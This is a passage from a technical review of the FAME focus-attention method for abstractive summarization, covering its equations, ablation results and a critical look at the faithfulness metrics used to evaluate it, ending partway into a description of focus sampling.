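$W_1$ and $W_2$ are new learned matrices. The gelu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. $E$ is the embedding matrix, which contains one vector for each vocabulary token and which the decoder already uses to compute its logits. Each source token therefore gets about 50,000 scores, one for each vocabulary token. Because $h_i$ represents the token in context, "Falkirk" can give high scores to different words in a football report and in a report about flooding.

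2. It averages these lists, using the cross-attention weights of the last decoder layer, to get the focus bias:

$$f_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, t_{x_i}$$

3. It adds the focus bias to the decoder's logits and applies softmax:

$$P(w) = \text{softmax}(z_t + f_t)_w$$

The scores $t_{x_i}$ stay the same for the whole summary, but the attention weights change at every step, so the bias changes too. This changing bias is an advantage over the fixed topic distribution of Ailem and colleagues.

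A plain average of the same lists, with equal weight for all $n$ source tokens, gives the topic distribution:

$$t_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_{x_i}$$

The decoder doesn't use $t_X$ in ordinary summarization, but training does.

FAME's two new matrices have about 8 million parameters. Aralikatte and colleagues added them to summarizers with about 455 million parameters, an increase of less than 2%. The increase is small because FAME reuses $E$, and a separate matrix of that size would need about 51 million parameters.

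Reusing $E$ also allows a simpler description of the method. The decoder's ordinary logits are $z_t = s_t E$, where $s_t$ is its final vector at step $t$. If $g_i$ stands for $\text{gelu}(h_i W_1) W_2$, the biased logits are

$$z_t + f_t = s_t E + \sum_i a_{t,i}\, g_i E = \Big(s_t + \sum_i a_{t,i}\, g_i\Big) E$$

Adding a bias to 50,000 logits amounts to adding one source-based vector to the decoder's final vector. A Transformer's cross-attention layers do much the same thing, but FAME adds a shortcut that takes source information straight to the output.

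### When the topical word wins

In the Walsall example, suppose the source token "Leahy" gives scores of 2.0 to "Leahy", 1.5 to "defender", 0.5 to "Paddy" and 0 to "Falkirk". The source token "Falkirk" gives 2.0 to "Falkirk", 1.0 to "defender" and 0 to the rest. The other source tokens give 0 to everything. With attention weights of 0.60 on "Leahy" and 0.25 on "Falkirk", the bias for "defender" is 0.60 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.15.

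| Next token | Logit | Focus bias | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defender | 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Paddy | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Leahy | 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Falkirk | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

FAME makes "defender" the most likely token instead of "Paddy", but "defender" isn't in the source either. The pointer-generator could not have made "defender" more likely. "Falkirk" becomes less likely even though its bias is positive, because the other three tokens gain more or start with higher scores.

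Whether this is an improvement depends on the source. "Defender" would be faithful to the real BBC article, where Leahy is described as a left-back. The invented one-line source doesn't include his position, so here the word is a plausible extrinsic hallucination.

A stronger bias would not help. "Leahy" gets only slightly more bias than "defender" (1.20 against 1.15) and starts half a point behind, so the bias would have to be more than ten times as large for "Leahy" to overtake it. The scores would have to separate words that appear in the source from words that are merely associated with it. The embedding matrix makes this harder because tokens with similar vectors in $E$ get similar scores from every source token, so an article that supports "defender" will probably also raise the score of "midfielder".

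Raising the scores of the right words also does not ensure that the summary connects them correctly. In one XSum article, Australia asks Israel to withdraw a diplomat over forged Australian passports that killers had used in Dubai, while the Israeli government says there is no proof that it was behind the killing. A model with FAME wrote that Australia made the request after Israel "admitted it used forged passports". The sentence is on topic, but the article reports no such admission. The same model without FAME made a different error, writing that Australia had asked Australia to withdraw the diplomat.

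### Training the scores on the reference summary

The formulas alone don't make the scores topical. Aralikatte and colleagues therefore add a second training loss, which teaches $t_X$ to predict the content words of the reference summary:

$$L_{\text{topic}} = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\Big(y_w \log \sigma(t_{X,w}) + (1-y_w)\log\big(1-\sigma(t_{X,w})\big)\Big)$$

$V$ is the vocabulary. The label $y_w$ is 1 if token $w$ occurs in the reference summary and is not one of the 500 most frequent tokens, and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a separate estimate of whether the summary contains that token. Despite the name "topic distribution", the scores do not add up to one.

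In the Walsall example, the averages over the five source tokens are 0.5 for "defender", 0.4 for "Leahy" and "Falkirk", and 0.1 for "Paddy". The sigmoid turns these into 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.52. If the reference is "Walsall have signed Luke Leahy", only "Leahy" has the label 1, so training raises its score and lowers the other three. The size of each adjustment depends on the distance between the sigmoid value and the label, which is 0.40 for "Leahy" and 0.62 for "defender". Over many articles, this loss moves each word's sigmoid value towards the probability that a reference summary for such an article contains the word. "Defender" would end up with a high score only if journalists often use it in summaries of similar reports.

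Excluding frequent tokens keeps the loss focused on content words. Words such as "the" and "have" occur in summaries on every subject, so predicting them would teach the network nothing about the topic. The formula treats excluded tokens as absent even when they are in the reference, so training lowers their topic scores, and the decoder's own logits have to make up for it. Aralikatte and colleagues used validation data to choose how many tokens to exclude, settling on 500 for XSum and 1,000 for CNN/DailyMail.

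The final loss gives equal weight to the topic loss and the usual next-token loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.5\, L + 0.5\, L_{\text{topic}}$$

Even with equal weights, the topic loss can have less influence on training because it is an average over about 50,000 tokens, nearly all of which are easy to rule out.

The topic loss also ignores word order and position. It uses a plain average over the source tokens, so when the reference contains "Leahy", it raises the score for "Leahy" equally at every source token, including "for". The network can learn which source tokens should support which summary words only from the next-token loss, which depends on the attention weights.

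### What the ablation and the oracle show

Aralikatte and colleagues added FAME to two summarizers with the same 24-layer design. One, ROBERTAS2S, starts its encoder and decoder from the pretrained language model RoBERTa, but its cross-attention starts from random weights. The other is a version of PEGASUS that they pretrained themselves, including its cross-attention. The versions with FAME are called ROBFAME and PEGFAME. The table gives their scores on XSum.

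| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBERTAS2S | 41.45 | 18.79 | 33.90 |
| ROBFAME without the topic loss | 41.27 | 18.86 | 33.90 |
| ROBFAME | 42.15 | 19.68 | 34.81 |
| ROBFAME with the right tokens | 72.22 | 42.22 | 53.89 |
| PEGASUS (their version) | 44.85 | 22.26 | 37.03 |
| PEGFAME without the topic loss | 44.54 | 22.00 | 36.83 |
| PEGFAME | 45.31 | 22.75 | 37.46 |
| PEGFAME with the right tokens | 82.39 | 60.61 | 69.19 |

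Without the topic loss, the focus bias brings no significant gain, and ROUGE-1 is slightly lower for both models. This may be because the bias mostly adds another route for source information to a network that already has 24 layers of cross-attention. With the topic loss, ROUGE-1 rises by 0.70 points for ROBERTAS2S and 0.46 for PEGASUS, and both gains are significant.

The published results don't include a model with the topic loss but no focus bias. Learning to predict the summary's words might by itself improve the encoder's vectors, and the decoder could benefit through ordinary cross-attention. The results therefore show that the topic loss is necessary for the gain, but not that the gain comes from changing the logits.

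For the rows "with the right tokens", Aralikatte and colleagues replaced the predicted topic distribution with one taken from the reference summary. In this oracle test, PEGFAME's ROUGE-1 score rises to 82.39. Its ROUGE-2 score reaches 60.61, so the model evidently also puts many of the words in the right order. These results show that the bias can steer a decoder very effectively and that the weak point is predicting the right words.

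The oracle score is not a realistic target, because the model receives words from the same reference summary that ROUGE compares its output with. For the Leahy article, these words would include "Luke", which no model could infer from the text. A high oracle score also does not mean that the summary is faithful. Most XSum references contain something the article does not support, so the oracle steers the decoder towards those additions too.

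### Is copying a special case of focus attention?

Aralikatte and colleagues write that FAME "can be seen as a generalization of Pointer-generator" models. This description has some merit, because if every source token gave a score of 5 to itself and 0 to all other tokens, the focus bias would be five times the copy distribution. In the Walsall example, "Leahy" would get a bias of 3.0 and a probability of 0.76. Training could in principle produce such scores, and would be more likely to do so on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

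The idea is older than FAME. In machine translation, Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to prevent errors such as translating "Tunisia" as the Japanese word for "Norway", which fits the sentence but not the source. They took a lexicon that gives each source word a probability for each possible translation, averaged these probabilities with the attention weights to get $p_{\text{lex}}$, and added the logarithm to the logits:

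$$P(w) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t + \log(p_{\text{lex}} + 0.001)\big)_w$$

They point out that copy models correspond to a lexicon in which every word translates only to itself. In the Walsall example, such a lexicon would give "Leahy" a probability of 0.79 and "Paddy" less than 0.01. This method is much stricter than FAME because the logarithm lowers the logit of a word without support from the lexicon by almost 7.

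Arthur and colleagues also tried mixing the lexicon's probabilities with the network's, as a pointer-generator would. On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, with a lexicon learned from the training data, the bias raised the BLEU translation score from 20.86 to 23.20, while mixing lowered it to 18.19. With a general dictionary that covered the data poorly, mixing did better than the bias, most clearly on travel conversations (51.04 against 49.08). Their mixing weight was the same at every step, whereas $p_{\text{gen}}$ adapts, so the comparison is not quite fair to copying. The results still suggest that a bias on the logits works best when its scores are reliable for the text.

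Unlike in a pointer-generator, however, a very low vocabulary logit in FAME can keep a word unlikely despite strong attention, as it can in Goodman and colleagues' logit mixing. If the logit of "Leahy" in the worked example were −5 instead of 1, FAME would raise it only to −3.8, and the word's probability would be below 0.001. In a pointer-generator with $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.5$, copying alone would give the word a probability of 0.30. A larger score could offset the low logit, but the encoder computes the scores before the decoder has written a word, so they cannot adapt to the decoder's logits at each step.

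The other limitation comes from the embedding matrix. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence whose next word should be either "king" or "woman". In many embedding matrices, the vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to roughly the same vector as those for "queen" and "man". A word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the decoder's vector, so the two pairs of logits must also have roughly the same sum. If "king" and "woman" both have a logit of 5, the logits of "queen" and "man" add up to about 10, and at least one of those words is at least roughly as likely as the two correct ones. This restriction is known as the softmax bottleneck.

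A pointer-generator avoids the bottleneck because copied probability doesn't pass through $E$. FAME still has the bottleneck because its bias only shifts the decoder's vector before that vector is multiplied by $E$.

This difference may matter more than the copying itself. Chang and colleagues tested the language model GPT-2 with a pointer-generator and with a simpler design that has no pointer but uses a second decoder vector to score the words already in the text. On web text, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 18.74 with neither addition, 18.43 with the pointer-generator and 18.48 with the second vector. Most of the pointer-generator's advantage therefore came from getting around the bottleneck, at least in next-word prediction. A combination of such methods also raised the FactCC score of a small T5 summarizer by 2 points on both CNN/DailyMail and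 XSum.

The results on CNN/DailyMail, where copying matters most, offer little support for the claim either. ROBFAME scored 0.39 points higher than ROBERTAS2S on ROUGE-1 but 0.23 points lower on ROUGE-2. Aralikatte and colleagues suspect that ROBFAME doesn't copy enough because its cross-attention is not pretrained. PEGFAME improved on PEGASUS, from 42.62 to 42.95 ROUGE-1.

They also support the claim with two text-editing tasks in which most of the output repeats the input. PEGFAME set new records at the time, but PEGASUS without FAME also beat the earlier records. Adding FAME raised the share of exactly correct outputs from 67.4% to 67.8% for joining sentences and from 16.6% to 16.8% for splitting them. FAME can learn to favor source words, but it is better described as a relative of the pointer-generator than as a general form of it.

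### Does it depend less on faithful references?

Aralikatte and colleagues also claim that FAME is "less vulnerable to reference divergence issues", meaning that it is harmed less by training on reference summaries that contain material missing from the source. This is surprising, because the labels for the topic loss come from those same references. If "Paddy" appears in a reference, the loss raises the score for "Paddy", whether or not the name appears in the article. They add that the focus bias can learn any relevant property of the references. On XSum, one such property is that the references often include details missing from the article.

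A reasonable argument supports the claim, though the paper doesn't make it. The topic scores depend only on the source, so training can raise them for added words only when the source makes those words predictable. Among reports about little-known footballers, any given first name occurs in only a few reference summaries, so its topic score should stay low, while the score for a surname in the article should rise. The next-token loss, by contrast, trains the decoder to write some first name before the surname, so the topic loss should help in the case of "Paddy".

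The argument fails for additions that follow a pattern. If most reference summaries of transfer reports mention a contract, the topic loss will raise the scores of "contract" and "deal" for every transfer report, including those that give no terms. After writing "contract", the decoder tends to add a length, even if the article doesn't give one. Something similar happens with well-known people, but those additions are usually right. An article that mentions "Mr Juncker" would raise the scores of "Commission" and "President" because they appear in so many summaries about him.

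FAME probably protects against random unsupported details better than against habitual ones, but Aralikatte and colleagues did not test this. Their automatic faithfulness scores on XSum rose slightly with FAME, but that could have other causes. One could test this directly by training the same model with and without FAME, on both the full XSum dataset and a version with only faithful references, to see whether FAME reduces the damage from the unfaithful ones.

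### Sharp and smooth topic distributions

ROBFAME learned topic distributions concentrated on a few tokens, while PEGFAME's are spread over many. Aralikatte and colleagues measured the slope of the line from the highest score in $t_X$ to the hundredth highest. On the XSum test set, it averaged 1.25 for ROBFAME and 0.45 for PEGFAME.

"Focus Attention: Promoting Faithfulness and Diversity in Summarization" attributes this difference between ROBFAME and PEGFAME to how their cross-attention is initialized. In ROBFAME, the cross-attention and the focus parameters both start from random values and can learn to complement each other. PEGFAME's cross-attention has already learned to bring in source information, and the paper describes a "push-pull effect" between it and the focus bias. This explanation is plausible and fits PEGFAME's smaller ROUGE gain, but comparing the two models can't confirm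 it because their whole pretraining differs.

A sharper distribution has a stronger effect on the output. If all the scores in the Walsall example were twice as large, "Paddy" would fall from 0.28 to 0.15, and "defender" would rise from 0.39 to 0.48. Sharpening makes words that don't fit the topic less likely and those that fit best more likely, whether or not the source supports them. It is most useful when the decoder may choose only among the highest-scoring tokens, and in that setting ROBFAME outperforms PEGFAME.

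In *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025) added a constant to the logits of words from a chosen LDA topic in two small language models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, without any training. As expected, the summaries used more of the topic's words, and moderate constants did not lower ROUGE-L. With constants above 10, the bias was too strong, and the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words and stopped making sense. Adding 10 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which is enough to make the model choose topic words even where they are ungrammatical.

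Braun and colleagues got better results from a rule that boosts a topic word only if the model already gives it a minimum probability, because the model still determines the grammar. They tested the rule on at most 50 articles per setting and did not measure faithfulness. In the Walsall example, where "defender" already has a probability of 0.28, the rule would rank it first if it were on the topic list. A word can fit both the sentence and the topic without appearing in the source.

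## Whether focus attention makes summaries more faithful

FAME's formulas don't guarantee more faithful summaries, because a word can fit an article's topic even if the article doesn't support it. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from tests. Aralikatte and colleagues tested it with three automatic measures of faithfulness on all 11,334 articles in the XSum test set, and with two of those measures on CNN/DailyMail.

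### Results on XSum

The first two measures are the entailment score and FEQA, which checks answers from the summary against answers from the article. The third is a classifier that Aralikatte and colleagues trained to label each summary as faithful or unfaithful. The last column gives the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article.

| | Entailment | FEQA | Faithful according to the classifier | Words found in the article |
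|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBERTAS2S | 39.1 | 19.8 | 21.5% | 71.1% |
| ROBFAME | 41.3 | 21.2 | 22.7% | 72.5% |
| PEGASUS (their version) | 43.6 | 24.5 | 27.0% | 73.8% |
| PEGFAME | 44.8 | 24.8 | 27.3% | 74.3% |

All six faithfulness scores rise with FAME. The three gains for ROBERTAS2S are significant at the 1% level, but none of the gains for PEGASUS are, even though the test set is large enough to detect quite small effects. The classifier accepts about 136 more summaries from ROBFAME than from ROBERTAS2S, and about 34 more from PEGFAME than from PEGASUS.

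Better pretraining improves faithfulness much more than FAME does. The two baselines have the same design, but only PEGASUS was pretrained to regenerate important sentences removed from web pages and news articles. Without FAME, PEGASUS scores 4.5 points higher than ROBERTAS2S on entailment, 4.7 higher on FEQA and 5.5 higher on the classifier. FAME adds 2.2, 1.4 and 1.2 points to ROBERTAS2S, so ROBFAME remains below plain PEGASUS on every measure.

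PEGFAME's summary of the article about Australia, Israel and the forged passports is slightly more faithful than PEGASUS's. The PEGASUS summary wrongly states that the passports "were issued by Israel", when according to the article, Israeli authorities counterfeited them. The PEGFAME summary states only that Australia had expelled an Israeli diplomat over their use. But both summaries describe the man killed in Dubai as a "Hamas militant", and the article doesn't mention Hamas. The reference summary does, so this is the kind of addition that training on XSum encourages.

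### Results on CNN/DailyMail

| | Entailment | Not contradicted by the article | FEQA | Questions per summary | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBERTAS2S | 88.8 | 96.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| ROBFAME | 87.3 | 96.3 | 35.2 | 19.3 | 55.5 |
| PEGASUS (their version) | 90.9 | 97.5 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 58.1 |
| PEGFAME | 91.0 | 97.6 | 41.1 | 21.1 | 58.5 |

Here FAME lowers the entailment and FEQA scores of ROBERTAS2S by about as much as it raised them on XSum. PEGASUS improves very slightly.

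Aralikatte and colleagues again suspect that ROBFAME copies too little without pretrained cross-attention. They add that the FEQA scores are not fully comparable, because ROBFAME's summaries are about three words longer and lead to 1.2 more questions on average.

The copying explanation is incomplete. ROBERTAS2S has the same untrained cross-attention but does better without FAME, so the focus bias must somehow hurt performance. The share of summary words found in the article also hardly changes, from 92.7% to 92.5%. This figure counts single words, though, so ROBFAME could still be copying fewer whole phrases. A simpler possibility is that the bias favors associated words, which are useful on XSum but compete with the article's own wording on CNN/DailyMail.

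### How far to trust the three measures

The paper contains no human ratings of faithfulness. Aralikatte and colleagues call such ratings "prohibitively expensive" for their purposes and cite research on the shortcomings of human evaluation. The value of their results therefore depends on how well the automatic measures match human judgment.

The paper says the entailment score measures whether the summary entails the document, which is the wrong way round but probably a slip in the wording. A summary of three or four sentences can hardly entail a whole article, because it leaves out many of the article's facts. The scores on CNN/DailyMail are around 90, which makes sense only if the classifier checks whether the article supports the summary. The paper's discussion of that dataset also uses the right direction when it refers to summaries "entailed by or neutral to the document".

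The entailment score is informative about faithfulness. In the 2020 annotation study, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between entailment and human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1. They also used entailment to choose one of the four systems' summaries for each article. Annotators had judged 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

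A score that helps to choose between summaries can still be unreliable for small differences between models. In the same study, the entailment classifier accepted 34.6% of TRANS2S's summaries and 29.6% of TCONVS2S's, but annotators judged TRANS2S slightly less faithful, at 20.7% against 21.5%. Annotators therefore did not favor the model with a 5-point lead in entailment, and FAME's largest gain in entailment is only 2.2 points. The classifier was also trained on pairs of single sentences, and Maynez and colleagues warn that it is not ideal for whole BBC articles.

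The classifier was trained on 450 of the 500 reference summaries from the same annotation study, with the other 50 held back for checking. Its training data included no summaries written by models. Intrinsic hallucinations are much rarer in the references than in models' summaries, so the classifier had only about 33 examples of them to learn from and could easily miss a sentence like "Walsall have signed Falkirk".

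On the 50 held-back pairs, the correlation with human judgment was 0.39 for the classifier and 0.44 for entailment. Aralikatte and colleagues conclude that the classifier is an efficient substitute for human evaluation on XSum. But with so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the classifier and 0.2 to 0.6 for entailment. The pairs also used reference summaries, so the check does not show how well either measure works on summaries generated by ROBFAME or PEGFAME.

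**Question answering** is the weakest of the three measures. Maynez and colleagues tried a similar one and found a correlation of only 0.04 with human judgments of faithfulness. The questions can miss the error in a summary. For example, one system's summary blamed the collapse of a coal mine on the loss of a coal mine. The question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gives the expected answer, "coal". An unfaithful summary can also lead to a question with a false premise, which the answering model may still happen to answer as expected.

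### What later tests of the metrics found

Tests of FEQA itself were not much more encouraging. *GO FIGURE* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.04 on 250 annotated XSum summaries, which is not significant and has the wrong sign. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* also found no significant correlation for FEQA. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tested other ways of comparing the two answers, but none did better than FEQA's usual word-overlap comparison, which had a correlation of at most 0.20. This was lower than the correlation for ROUGE-2, contrary to what FEQA's developers had reported.

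Entailment-based metrics generally did better, but less so on XSum. In FRANK, they correlated with human judgment about four times as strongly on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum. Durmus and colleagues found that human annotators also agree less about faithfulness on XSum, so the metrics are not the only source of difficulty.

Newer metrics have improved on these results, though unevenly. *QAFactEval* (2021) presents a question-answering metric that does well on most datasets. A version that adds entailment does too, but not on Maynez and colleagues' XSum annotations. Even MiniCheck, the classifier in Onyshchuk and colleagues' 2026 comparison, misclassified about a quarter of the XSum examples. Applying such a metric to FAME's summaries would give stronger evidence than the original three measures.

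Small differences in entailment scores have also failed to match human ratings in a direct comparison. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) introduces FROST, a version of PEGASUS that lists the names it will use before it writes the summary. The paper reports both entailment scores and human ratings of faithfulness, from 1 to 5, on XSum. On articles whose references contain names missing from the article, PEGASUS had the higher entailment score (0.402 against 0.371), but people rated FROST more faithful (3.31 against 3.15). On the other articles, among the four systems trained on all of XSum, the one with the highest entailment score had the lowest human rating. The human ratings were also close together, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. But the differences in entailment were larger than any that FAME produced.

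### Do the metrics mostly reward copying?

A metric may give high scores to summaries that repeat the article's wording, even if what they claim is wrong. In the Walsall example, "Walsall have signed Leahy" and "Walsall have signed Falkirk" each share two of their four words with the source. A measure of word overlap would score them equally, although only the first is faithful.

In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared two trained faithfulness metrics, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of 16 summarizers on CNN/DailyMail. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. They also compared both metrics with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings but 0.76 with density. FactCC's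 correlations were 0.36 and 0.59.

They then measured how often each metric gave the more faithful of two systems the better score. The last column covers only pairs of systems that were highly faithful without copying long passages.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

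Over all pairs, the trained metrics were no better than density. Among the faithful systems that copy little, they did worse than chance. The metric in the last row has a second component that predicts density from the metric's internal representation of the text, and training changes that representation until the prediction fails. Its better results suggest that many of the other metrics' errors came from relying on copying.

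The study did not test the two metrics that Aralikatte and colleagues took from others, or any XSum summaries. But FAME's evaluation also compares systems that copy similar amounts and differ only slightly in faithfulness. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) found the same tendency on Gigaword headlines, where models that copied more got higher entailment scores.

Even copying text directly from the source does not guarantee a faithful summary. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries from 16 systems and classified the errors that can occur in copied text, including pronouns that seem to refer to the wrong person, sentences that depend on missing context, and selections that mislead as a whole.

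### A later human rating of FAME

In *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022) had people rate FAME's summaries of 50 XSum articles. The researchers drew the articles at random from those whose reference summaries contain names or numbers missing from the article, because these are especially hard for models to summarize faithfully. Three people rated each summary from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 4 (entirely faithful).

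| | Human rating | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| FAME | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| PEGASUS (original) | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| FROST | 2.63 | 0.37 |

FAME's rating was significantly lower than that of PEGASUS, but we can't separate the effect of focus attention from that of a weaker starting model using these ratings. The comparison used the original PEGASUS, which has 568 million parameters. PEGFAME has about 463 million and builds on a version of PEGASUS that Aralikatte and colleagues pretrained themselves. That version was already weaker, scoring 44.85 ROUGE-1 on XSum against the original's 47.56, and the human evaluation did not include it.

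The results on these 50 articles raise a doubt about Aralikatte and colleagues' claim that FAME suffers less than other methods from reference summaries that go beyond the article. If the claim is right, FAME should do comparatively well on these articles, but the opposite seems to have happened. On the full test set, PEGFAME's entailment score was 0.448, while the original PEGASUS scored about 0.47, calculated from the figures in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts*. PEGFAME therefore scored about 0.02 lower on the full test set and 0.16 lower on the hard articles. Fifty articles are too few to settle the matter, and the weaker starting model may itself do worse on hard articles.

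FAME also invented a first name for the footballer Leahy. Its summary, printed by Narayan and colleagues, says that Walsall have signed "Falkirk defender Alex Leahy on a two-year deal". "Alex" is as unfounded as the "Paddy" that PEGASUS supplied. One might have expected FAME to help here too, since no single first name should have a high topic score. The two-year term happens to match the reference, but the article doesn't state it.

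The entailment score did somewhat better in the same evaluation; its correlation with the human ratings was 0.59. However, some of the summaries came from random sampling and contained obvious nonsense, which probably made good and bad summaries easier to tell apart.

### The trade-off curve

FAME's summaries also repeat slightly more of the article's words than those of the models it builds on. If copying more tends to make a summary more faithful, the extra copying may explain part of FAME's gain. Ladhak and colleagues developed a way to check this by comparing a model's faithfulness with that of an ordinary summarizer that copies just as much.

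They first calculated coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source, for every reference summary in the training data. They divided the data into four parts by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each, with no special measures to improve faithfulness. Three people then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. These are the results on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence:

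| Training data | Coverage of the model's summaries | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form the trade-off curve. If $F$ is a system's faithfulness, $c$ its coverage and $T(c)$ the height of the curve at that coverage, its effective faithfulness is

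$$F_{\text{eff}} = F - T(c)$$

A positive value means the system is more faithful than an ordinary model that copies equally often. The table gives this value for four other systems, with the curve interpolated linearly between its points.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
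| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability. DAE training ignores the words of a reference summary that the DAE metric labels as unsupported. Both methods were below the curve, although they look like clear improvements over ordinary BART. On the other dataset, a collection of how-to instructions, DAE training was above the curve and Loss Truncation below it.

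Ladhak and colleagues' Gigaword figures do not quite support their conclusion that such methods improve faithfulness mainly by copying more. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8, but at that part of the curve relating coverage to faithfulness, the extra coverage corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness. It is safer to conclude that the method did no better than training BART on a suitable quarter of the data, since the model trained on the third quarter was almost as faithful and copied less. With only 200 articles per system, differences of a point or two could also be due to chance.

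The selector shows that the trade-off is not fixed. For each article, it chooses the least extractive summary from the four quarter-trained models that a classifier labels faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues replaced the classifier with human judgments, the chosen summaries were 98.0% faithful at a coverage of only 63.6%. So for most articles, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary, often in fairly new wording.

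*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a different correction that combines factuality and abstractiveness into one score and needs no extra models. On XSum, human factuality judgments gave BART 45.3 and BERTSUM 36.8, while the adjusted scores are 56.9 and 52.1. The adjustment nearly halves BART's lead because BERTSUM uses more new wording. But a combined score also rewards new wording for its own sake, whereas the curve shows only whether a system beats an ordinary model at the same level of copying.

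### A method that beats the curve

Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, report a summarizer above the Gigaword curve, using the same articles and instructions for annotators. Unlike FAME, it leaves the decoder's formulas alone and changes the training:

- In pretraining, the model learns to generate a sentence that is both important and, according to FactCC, consistent with the rest of the text.
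- Before training on summaries, a corrector removes or replaces names in the references that the article doesn't contain. If the article says only "Arteta", it shortens "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta".
- An additional loss teaches the model to tell correct summaries from versions with the wrong names.
- A mask token inserted into the article makes summarization resemble the pretraining task.

On XSum, people judged 39.7% of FactPEGASUS's summaries factual, compared with 27.3% for a PEGASUS model of similar size, a significant difference. FactPEGASUS's summaries were not noticeably less informative, though their ROUGE-L score was lower, at 31.17 compared with 33.17.

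Most of this gain probably comes from the corrected references. With the new pretraining alone, 59.3% of the XSum summaries had an error according to the DAE metric. The corrector reduced this to 39.0%, while the additional loss by itself reduced it only to 57.6%. These are automatic scores, but a drop of 20 points is far larger than any improvement from FAME. The corrector directly addresses the problem in the Leahy article, because it would change "Luke Leahy" to "Leahy" in the reference before the model could learn to guess a first name.

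The result on the curve is less informative about XSum, because Wan and Bansal placed the model only on the Gigaword curve, and its automatic scores improved much less on Gigaword than on XSum.

### Is FAME's gain more than extra copying?

None of the studies discussed here places FAME on a trade-off curve, but a rough estimate is possible. ROBFAME's share of words from the article rose by 1.4 points. On Gigaword, at a similar level of coverage, that increase would correspond to about 0.8 points of faithfulness. ROBFAME's actual gain, measured by the trained classifier, was 1.2 points. For PEGFAME, the extra 0.5 points of overlap would correspond to about 0.1 points, out of a gain of 0.3. Extra copying could therefore explain a substantial part of ROBFAME's small improvement. The comparison is loose because the Gigaword estimates come from human ratings of headlines, while the FAME gains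 come from a classifier's judgments of BBC summaries.

ROBFAME's summaries are also slightly shorter (20.8 words against 21.2), and fewer of them repeat a content word (20.7% against 24.2%). A shorter summary has fewer chances for error, which helps when one unsupported detail makes the whole summary unfaithful.

A proper curve for XSum would be hard to interpret. Ladhak and colleagues left the dataset out because so many of its references contain hallucinations. The references with the highest coverage would tend to have the fewest added names and details. A model trained on them would copy more and also learn to guess less, and the curve could not separate the two effects.

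Word overlap can also rise without more copying. "Walsall have signed Paddy Leahy" takes two of its five words from the invented source, so its coverage is 40%. Removing "Paddy" raises coverage to 50%, although the model has copied nothing more. FAME's higher overlap could therefore mean that it repeats more of the article or that it invents slightly less. To find out which, annotators would have to mark the unsupported words in summaries from the same model with and without focus attention.

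## Restricting the words and names a decoder may use

Focus attention changes words' scores but leaves every word possible, so FAME could still write "Alex Leahy". A stricter decoder forbids words or names that the source doesn't seem to support, but it must then write something else, which may also be wrong.

### Focus sampling

Aralikatte and colleagues designed focus sampling mainly to produce several different summaries of the same article. Beam search always gives the same summary, and random sampling gives variety but often picks poor words. Focus sampling puts the randomness into the list of permitted words:

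1. Draw $k$ tokens at random from the topic distribution $t_X$, which gives high scores to words likely to occur in the reference summary. Call this set $V_k$.
2. Add the set $F$ of very frequent tokens (500 on XSum), so that the decoder has the function words it needs for a grammatical sentence.
3. Forbid all other tokens for the whole summary:

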